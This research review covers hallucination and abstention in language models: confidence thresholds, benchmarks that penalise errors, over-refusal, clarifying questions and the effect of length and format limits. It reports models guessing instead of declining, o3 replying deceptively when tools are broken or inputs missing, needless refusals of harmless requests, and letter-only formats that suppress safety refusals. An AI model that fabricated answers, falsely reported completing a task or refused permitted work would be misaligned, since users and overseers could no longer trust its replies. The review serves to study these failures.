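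The need for ground truth is a more basic problem. HALT needs ground truth only during training, so it is the most practical of these methods for a company that trains its own models. It worked on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding, which have reference answers, but a general chatbot also gets requests for advice or for the history of somebody's village. It is an open question whether the caution carries over to such requests. Each setting of HALT also requires a separately trained model, so a user couldn't adjust the caution.

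Conformal deletion needs checked prompts that resemble the live ones, but a public chatbot's traffic changes with the news. It also needs enough of them. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly set the cutoff on a random half of their 50 prompts and tested it on the other half, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An operator who calibrated once with so few prompts and aimed for 80% could easily end up near 70%.

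All the methods that work from memory also depend on the model being less confident in its errors than in its true statements. It often is, but Spataru and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.41 between sentence-level disagreement and accuracy. If a model has learned from a careless web page that Penrow trained in Edinburgh, it may repeat the claim in every version it writes. Comparing the versions would then give the false claim the highest score, and the software might instead delete the true but rarely mentioned statement about the gold medal.

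## Abstention and refusal as levers in their own right

A model writing a biography of Harriet Penrow can leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest. If the user asks only for her birth year, the model usually has to either answer or decline. How often it should decline depends on the model's confidence and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose a model gets 100 such questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 80% sure of 20, 60% sure of another 20 and only 10% sure of the last 20. Suppose also that its confidence is well calibrated, so that it is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% sure, and so on. The developer can then choose how much confidence to require:

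| Confidence required | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 82.5% |
| 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Raising the confidence requirement reduces both errors and coverage, and each further increase loses more correct answers for every error avoided. Requiring 50% confidence avoids 18 errors and loses two correct answers, whereas raising the requirement from 75% to 90% avoids only four more errors and loses another 16 correct answers.

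### The confidence threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state the required confidence, t, in the prompt and score replies to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

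Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 70% sure should decline, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The 2025 paper prints the penalty as 2, which must be a slip, because answering at 70% would then score +0.1 on average. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct figure of 3. It also describes an equivalent scheme that may be easier to follow, in which a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and declining scores t.

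This is the rule that Jurayj and colleagues used, turned round. They started from the penalty and worked out the confidence required.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and it faces an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They show that

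share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the gap between how often the model produces the statements that the judge accepts and how often they occur in the training text. It should be small after ordinary pretraining. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, no pattern separates the true date from the 364 false ones. The judge then does little better than chance, and the model will often state a false date. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

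Later training can teach a model to decline instead, but most benchmarks don't reward declining. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, which is equivalent to setting the confidence threshold t to zero. A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for declining, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

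The 2026 paper shows how such scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. They report that the safeguard improves scores when the question states the penalty for an error.

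### Objections to blaming the benchmarks

Guessing clearly maximises the score on these tests, but it is less clear that the tests have made models guess. Showing that would require training the same model under two scoring schemes and comparing its behaviour, whereas the case study added a check to finished models. OpenAI concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the first paper, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can also accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with a small version of GPT-5. Preference training may also encourage guessing, if people tend to prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance.

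No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less serious than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Stating the threshold in the prompt avoids having to agree on the right one, since a good model should adapt to it. But ordinary users rarely state one, so the model would still need a sensible default.

The scheme also suits short questions better than long answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it can mark a biography wrong for one false statement, although readers would care how many there were. The scheme does not cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user has not said.

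### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's summary compares o4-mini with its successor, the thinking version of GPT-5 mini, on SimpleQA. The older model is slightly more accurate, answering 24% of questions correctly against 22%. But it answered 75% wrongly and declined only 1%, while GPT-5 mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The rates of right and wrong answers match those in the GPT-5 system card, which also gives results for other models. In the table below, the share declined is the remainder after right and wrong answers, and the last two columns apply a penalty of 1 or 3 points per error.

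| Model, no web access | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 55% | 40% | 5% | +15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | +8 | −84 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 nano (thinking) | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 | −82 |

GPT-5 mini made 49 fewer errors per hundred questions than o4-mini and gave only two fewer correct answers. It would probably have been wrong on most of the questions it declined. With a penalty of 3 for each error, it outscores the full GPT-5, which answered two and a half times as many questions correctly but declined only about 5%.

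Even so, GPT-5 mini was not cautious enough for a setting where errors are harmful. Only 46% of the answers it attempted were right. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, all five models score below zero, so answering "I don't know" every time would score higher. This comparison is harsh because nobody told the models about a penalty. GPT-5 mini also seems to have withheld some correct answers, since Kalai and colleagues report that it became more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt stated the scoring. Zhao, Hooi and Ng found that it guesses more at higher reasoning effort.

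### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks now subtract points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and declining neither adds nor subtracts points, so by the threshold rule it is worth answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

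The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy, and Claude 4.1 Opus followed with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's high position to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's high positions to accuracy. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers it. By this measure, the SimpleQA results above would give GPT-5 mini a rate of 33% and o4-mini a rate of 99%.

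The most accurate model has continued to differ from the most restrained one. In standings from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right at its highest reasoning setting. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third lowest, at 25%. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, which reports a net score.

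The test also counts towards the company's general ranking of models. Version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although accuracy still counts twice as much as avoiding hallucinations.

Giving a model permission to decline does not ensure that it will. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) describes a test in which 57 models were given the names of 200 invented bacterial species, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. About a third of the replies described the species anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. OpenAI suggests that judging when to abstain may be easier for a small model because it has few borderline cases. GPT-5 nano's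 result fits that idea, but Llama 3.2 3B is also small, so training probably matters more than size.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

A test made up entirely of invented species cannot detect a model that declines too often. Neither can the figure OpenAI reports from AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues with questions that lack needed information, rest on mistaken assumptions or have no answer. That figure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. GPT-5 (thinking) scored 0.53 and o3 scored 0.44, so GPT-5 still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

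GPT-5 improved on o3 by far more in three other tests. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 replied deceptively 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. The rate fell from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 47% to 17% in coding tasks with some obstacle. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs, broken tools and impossible coding jobs, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The much smaller gain on AbstentionBench suggests that this training generalized only partly to other kinds of unanswerable questions, though the two models also differ in other ways.

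Reasoning training has no consistent effect on abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggested that they used their reasoning to recognise questions they could not answer. But the later o4-mini hardly ever declined on the same benchmark, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning versions of models were worse at abstaining than ordinary versions. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, because a model rewarded only for its final answer learns to give one instead of declining.

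### What makes a model decline

A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence affects whether it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose an answer, and the researchers took its confidence from the probability it gave to that choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

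| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Allowed to abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, and it shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention, even though it was a worse guide to whether they were right.

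This was still a poor trade, because GPT-4o avoided 23 errors per hundred questions but lost 34 correct answers. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its other choices stayed the same, about 60% of its abstentions were over-refusals, on questions it would have answered correctly. The prompt encouraged these by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option and adding that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

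To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They recorded this activity on questions where the model was very sure and on questions where it was rather unsure, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model answered 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

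This is good evidence that something in the model's internal state controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the sets could partly represent a readiness to abstain. The push also did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on attempted questions was 59.2% when the model was pushed furthest toward abstaining and 53.7% when it was pushed furthest toward answering. The extra abstentions at the first extreme removed about one correct answer for every error they prevented.

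Telling a model which confidence threshold to use gave imprecise results. According to a line fitted to GPT-4o's responses, the model abstained half the time at 80% confidence when the prompt set the threshold at 46%. By the same line, an instruction to answer when more than 75% sure would work more like a threshold of 96%. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. A developer who puts a threshold in a prompt should therefore measure how the model responds to it.

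Small models may decline questions for reasons that have little to do with confidence. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, some about obscure facts and some about events after its training data ended. The model declined 147 questions, all about later events, and nearly all the questions about later events named a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, although it got more than half of them wrong. A recent date, rather than a lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered the refusals. When Kazei forced replies to begin like a refusal, only about a third became real refusals, and the rest gave an answer.

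### An instruction and a gate

Developers can instead put a check outside the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a gate, a program that can block the answer. The gate calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

where A is the agreement among three replies, P is how little the answer changes when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's content words that also occur in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable from the supplied text. The others had no useful source, conflicting sources, related but insufficient text, or a demand for a confident answer.

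| Model | Wrongly answered, no safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that the two safeguards complement each other. The gate never blocked an answerable question, while the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline one in ten of them. But with those two models, the gate missed 70% of the cases with conflicting sources, because the model would pick one source and repeat its claim consistently. At the lowest values reported for such cases (A = 0.67, P = 0.46, C = 0.26), S is about 0.54, just under the limit.

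The combination did no better than the instruction alone on the two stronger models. It blocks an answer if either safeguard would, so it also abstained needlessly wherever the instruction did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it prevented one more error in 50 questions than the instruction alone. The gate had a clearer advantage in a second test of 100 questions without any source text, where GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction only 62 times and the gate blocked every answer. However, this test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, and the lack of a source sets C to zero, which makes the gate stricter. A gate may be worth adding to a model that follows instructions badly, but these results give little reason to add one to a better model.

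### Refusing because an answer could do harm

Safety refusal lowers a different risk, that a correct answer will help someone cause harm, so the confidence threshold does not apply to it. If a user asks how to make a poison, an accurate answer is more dangerous than a mistaken one, so high confidence is no reason to give it. A model that knows little about Penrow should not cite a safety policy, because the user would conclude that the information exists but is forbidden, and might waste time rewording the request when a library could help.

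Safety metrics often don't capture the downsides of refusal. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI scores replies to requests for forbidden content on whether they are unsafe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Detecting over-refusal requires testing the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it declines.

OpenAI says it used to train models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. This works for openly malicious requests but works poorly when the user's intention is unclear, or when a general answer is safe and a detailed one is not, as often happens in biology and computer security. With GPT-5 it moved to safe completions, a training method based on the safety of the reply instead of the user's apparent intention, which rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy permits.

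Suppose a user asks which poisons botanists of Penrow's time used to protect dried plants from insects. A model trained to refuse might decline because of the word "poisons". A safe completion could name mercuric chloride and warn that old specimens may still carry it, without explaining how to make the compound.

OpenAI reports that safe completions improved safety, made the remaining failures less severe and made replies substantially more helpful. It bases this on a comparison of GPT-5 (thinking) with o3 and on controlled experiments, which matter because the two models differ in many other ways. The non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illicit activities, which OpenAI credits to the new training, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures on sexually exploitative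 content to be of low severity.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, treats a missing answer as a drawback but does not specify how serious it is. According to OpenAI's summary of the hallucination paper, the rules state that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe the resulting order as a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, and call it vague. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers would produce that order, so it fits a model that answers at 10% confidence as well as one that waits for 90%. Safe completions likewise treat an unnecessary refusal as a loss of helpfulness, but how much risk to accept to avoid one depends on the safety policy.

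## Clarifying questions and refusals under a length limit

A length limit may change the kind of reply a model gives as well as its length. A model told to be brief might decline to answer more often, because "I don't know" is short, or less often, because the instruction sounds like a demand for an answer. There is very little direct evidence on this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured abstention with and without a brevity instruction, but no published study seems to have done the same for clarifying questions. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that changed the answer's format rather than its length.

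A model told to be brief can still ask a clarifying question, since "Which one do you mean?" is shorter than most answers. A format such as "yes or no only" rules out that question. A hard cap on length doesn't restrict the kind of reply the model can give, but it may cut off the end.

### Abstaining in a few words

Moon gave 500 factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The basic prompt stated a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and told the models to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. Moon then varied the wording:

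| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule only | 20% |
| Threshold rule and "Keep your reply to a few words." | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule and a choice of the answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

The instruction to be brief more than halved the models' abstention rate, which was already too low. When the prompt ruled out abstaining, the models were right on only 35% to 61% of questions, so a model aiming for 75% accuracy should have declined to answer many of them.

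Lack of room cannot explain the drop, because the prompt that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" produced by far the most abstentions. That prompt both named the abstention reply and restricted the format, and Moon could not fully separate their effects. But restricting the format alone lowered abstention, while permission to abstain alone raised it, so naming the option probably matters more. The 91% abstention rate does not show good judgement, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with that prompt changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

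Part of the drop in abstentions may come from vague replies becoming definite ones. A language model graded the replies by their content, and in three of the four model families, nearly all the replies it counted as abstentions did not declare an abstention in their first sentence. A reply of a few words has little room to discuss a question without settling on an answer. Even if this explains part of the drop, the user would still get more confident guesses.

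Moon also trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to decline questions when it was unlikely to be right. At the 75% threshold, the trained model answered 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% when the brevity line came before the question. It also answered more questions, 32% to 42%, when Moon expressed the threshold as points lost for errors. A developer who adds "be brief" to a cautious chatbot should test its abstention again, although these results don't show that a large commercial model would react as strongly.

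Training a model to give short answers does not necessarily change how often it refuses. *Brevity Is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* examined models that describe images and answer questions about them.

The 2026 paper reports that models trained on more concise examples wrote shorter replies almost entirely because the answers themselves were shorter. Changes in the refusal rate explained at most 1.8% of the difference in length.

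### Why models seldom ask

Models rarely ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset based on real Google searches. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on the film. The models typically answered over 95% of the questions. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

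Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when prompted to judge ambiguity. These figures slightly overstate their ability, because many models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. The main prompt instructed the models to answer the question, which may have made clarifying questions less likely. Still, if a model asks for clarification on at most 5% of ambiguous questions, a brevity instruction can remove few clarifying questions.

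The way developers collect human preferences is a likely reason that models answer ambiguous requests instead of asking clarifying questions. Raters usually compare candidates for only the next reply in a conversation, so they don't see the better answer that a question might lead to. A complete answer therefore looks more helpful than a question, even if it assumes the wrong meaning.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, scored replies by what happened next. For each question they simulated k users, each with an expected answer yᵢ. If the model asked something, each user replied and the model then gave a final answer ŷᵢ. The score of the first reply was the share of users who ended up with the right answer:

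score = (number of users for whom ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / k

Suppose four people ask where Harriet Penrow was born, three meaning the illustrator and one meaning the trade-union organiser. A correct answer about the illustrator scores 3/4. Asking "Which Harriet Penrow do you mean?" scores 4/4 if the model can then answer correctly about both. If it can answer correctly only about the illustrator, both replies score 3/4, and the method breaks the tie in favour of answering directly.

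The researchers trained three small open models and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The F1 scores in the table compare the answers users received with those they wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by an ordinary preference model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
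| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by the later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the answers they later led to added four to six points over the ordinary preference model. Some of the benefit of asking may come from hints in the simulated users' replies, because GPT-4 played the users and knew the expected answers. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but less direct hints could have remained. Asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, which suggests that the extra exchange did more than clarify what the user meant.

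Teaching a model when to ask a clarifying question was harder. Models that could choose whether to ask did so on 56% to 61% of questions. For Llama 2, these choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices. The model did better at recognising when a direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

### Newer tests of clarification

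Ambiguous questions are common even in standard question sets. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to find questions that lacked needed details. The model flagged about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and over half of the questions in FRAMES.

Recent benchmarks check whether a model's clarifying questions obtain the missing information. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, which turns ordinary test questions into conversations. Some conversations leave out needed information, and others include misleading claims by the user. A simulated user reveals more only if the model asks, and a checklist records which points the model missed. The paper also reports better answers and questions after training with such checklists as a reward.

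*Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, 2026) uses 518 queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu, each in a full and a vague version. The model sees the vague version and may ask one to three questions. A second program answers from the full version, or replies "unknown" if it doesn't contain the information, and a third rewrites the query. Questions that asked only about the user's region often got "unknown", so they used up a turn without adding information. A model with room for only one short question therefore has to choose one that is likely to get a useful answer.

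*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much good clarification could help. The researchers took 653 questions about images from Korean online forums and rewrote each one to spell out what the user had left unsaid. This raised scores by 8 to 22 percentage points across 45 models, with the largest gains in smaller models. Asking real users to clarify would probably raise scores less, because they may not know what to add. The researchers also kept under 1% of the questions they collected, so the gain on typical questions could differ.

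### Formats with no room for doubt

Some formats prevent a model from asking a clarifying question or abstaining. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, for example, used the instruction "Answer ONLY: Yes or No". Software that makes a model fill in a form often prevents both too.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions with no answer in the material. One task showed a social media post with 12,400 likes but none of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite value. The table gives the share of answers that invented a reaction for six of the models.

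| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% figures partly reflect the test's design, since a model could avoid inventing something only by breaking the form. Haiku broke the form every time and explained the problem in prose. That is honest, but software expecting a completed form would treat it as a failure. An instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of six models when the form required a value.

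A second task shows that a closed list of choices is more dangerous than limited space. Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a call with no transcript. The model invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because that field offered only fixed choices. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

Giving models an option to decline to answer helps some much more than others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and told 11 models they could answer "none", but they still chose a wrong option 12% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. An option to decline can also cause over-refusal. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions led three models to abstain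 on 34.5% of them and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. The same change made little difference on questions with several lettered options.

Restricting the format also reduces refusals, which is useful if the request is harmless. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open models label texts for politeness, offensiveness or logical relations. The models wrongly refused more often when they could reply freely than when they had to give only a label.

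The same effect is worrying when the model should refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two small open models almost never refused multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including questions they usually refused in open form. The requirement to answer with only a letter, rather than the list of options, caused most of the change. A multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would refuse the same question in conversation.

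### What a hard cap removes from a refusal

A model usually settles on a safety refusal very early in its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. In Epifantsev and colleagues' data, 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. The first figure is less surprising because a program identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", but the data still suggest that the choice was already visible in the first word.

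*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that discourages unsafe text well beyond the opening of a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as that of standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state became clearer as a harmful reply went on. A model might therefore start to comply and then refuse, and a length cap could cut off that late refusal. When the refusal comes first, as it usually does, a cap instead cuts what follows it, such as the reason, a safer alternative or a pointer to help.

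How much a length cap removes from a refusal depends on the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the refusals of 16 models. GPT-4o and two Llama models mostly gave bare refusals, which a cap would hardly change. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 67% of its refusals with some alternative content, which a cap could cut short. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put an explanation first in 12% of its refusals, so a very tight cap might keep the explanation and lose the refusal. No study appears to have cut refusals at different lengths and counted what was left. If the model is instead told to be brief, it can leave out its reason for refusing and still tell the user where to find help.

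Caps can also mislead researchers who count abstentions. Moon tested an unfinished version of the model SmolLM3, which hit the 256-token cap in 99% of its replies. The grader treated many of the cut-off replies as abstentions, which gave the model an undeservedly good score for caution. Software can avoid such cuts by allowing a reply to end only at suitable points. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combined this with an instruction to be concise and shortened three open models' replies by 47.6%, with none cut off mid-structure in the main test.

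### One medical question under four prompts

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The answer depends partly on which tablets they take. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and can harm the kidneys when combined with some common types, including ACE inhibitors, ARBs and diuretics. The replies below are invented examples, not model output.

| Prompt | A good reply | A poor reply |
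|---|---|---|
| No limit | "It depends on the tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and with ACE inhibitors, ARBs or diuretics it can harm the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. Which tablets do you take?" | "Yes, ibuprofen is a common painkiller and is fine with most medicines. Take it with food." |
| "Be brief" | "Which tablets do you take?" | "Yes, with food." |
| "One word only" | "Depends." | "Yes." |
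| "Be brief, but ask or say you don't know if needed" | "Which tablets do you take?" | "I don't know." |

An instruction to be brief does not prevent the good reply, a clarifying question of only five words. Su and Cardie's results suggest that most models would answer instead of asking. Answering need not be dangerous, since "Best avoided; ask a pharmacist about paracetamol" is also brief and is cautious whichever tablets the user takes.

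A "one word only" limit rules out a useful question but still allows "Depends", which at least warns the user. A "yes or no only" limit would rule out that warning too. A hard cap of 22 words would cut off the long reply after "kidneys", at the end of a sentence, so the user would have no sign that the alternative and the question were missing.

The fourth prompt is the most sensible for a product that needs short replies, though its benefit is uncertain. Moon's results suggest that permission to abstain has a large effect on small models. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this permission has to stay in the prompt. The researchers trained a model with an "I don't know" instruction in half of the prompts, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero when the test prompts omitted it.

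Permitting the model to ask clarifying questions may have less effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared explicit instructions with ones that also specified fallback behaviour. With the fallback specified, the share of clarifying replies rose only from 33.1% to 35.1%, and refusals from 16.5% to 17.4%. Over-refusal is also a risk, as in the poor reply in the last row.

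### What a decisive experiment would measure

Researchers could settle much of this by giving current models the same questions under different length limits. They could compare no limit, instructions to answer in about 5, 20 or 50 words, a yes-or-no format and a hard cap, each with and without permission to ask a clarifying question or abstain. Another prompt would add an irrelevant sentence, to check that any effect comes from brevity rather than unfamiliar wording.

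The test would need to mix clear, ambiguous and unanswerable questions with harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, so that it also detects needless clarifying questions and refusals. Researchers would count answers, abstentions, clarifying questions, safety refusals and cut-off replies separately.

The rules in *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of how software agents handle incomplete tasks, would suit counting clarifying questions. Under these rules, a direct request to the user for information the task needs counts, but a rhetorical question, an expression of doubt or an optional follow-up does not. A simulated user could then reply, and researchers could also score the final answer and measure the extra time it took.

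The test would have to be fairly large because models so rarely ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie had 575 ambiguous questions, but researchers would need about 900 per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% in one model, assuming independent samples and the usual 5% significance level.

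## Limits on the length of a conversation

A developer can also limit how many messages a user and a chatbot exchange. Microsoft counts a question from the user and the reply to it as one turn. A cap on turns still allows replies of the same length, but it limits how much text the model has to work from, because the software sends it earlier messages along with each new one. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the Bing chatbot received the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results.

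Longer preceding text did not make GPT-4o less accurate within a single biography. But a conversation also contains the user's messages, which may be false, hostile or incomplete.

### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in a tone Microsoft had not intended. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) adds that researchers and journalists had made the chatbot seem emotional or reveal internal information.

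On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic and cleared the conversation. This limit was much tighter than necessary to address the reported problem, which had appeared at around 15 questions. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft justified the limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The second figure is weak support for a five-turn cap, which would also end a chat of 12 messages.

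Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a backlash against the cap on social media. Within a week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many testers wanted longer chats back, attributed the cap to "a handful of cases" and began to relax it.

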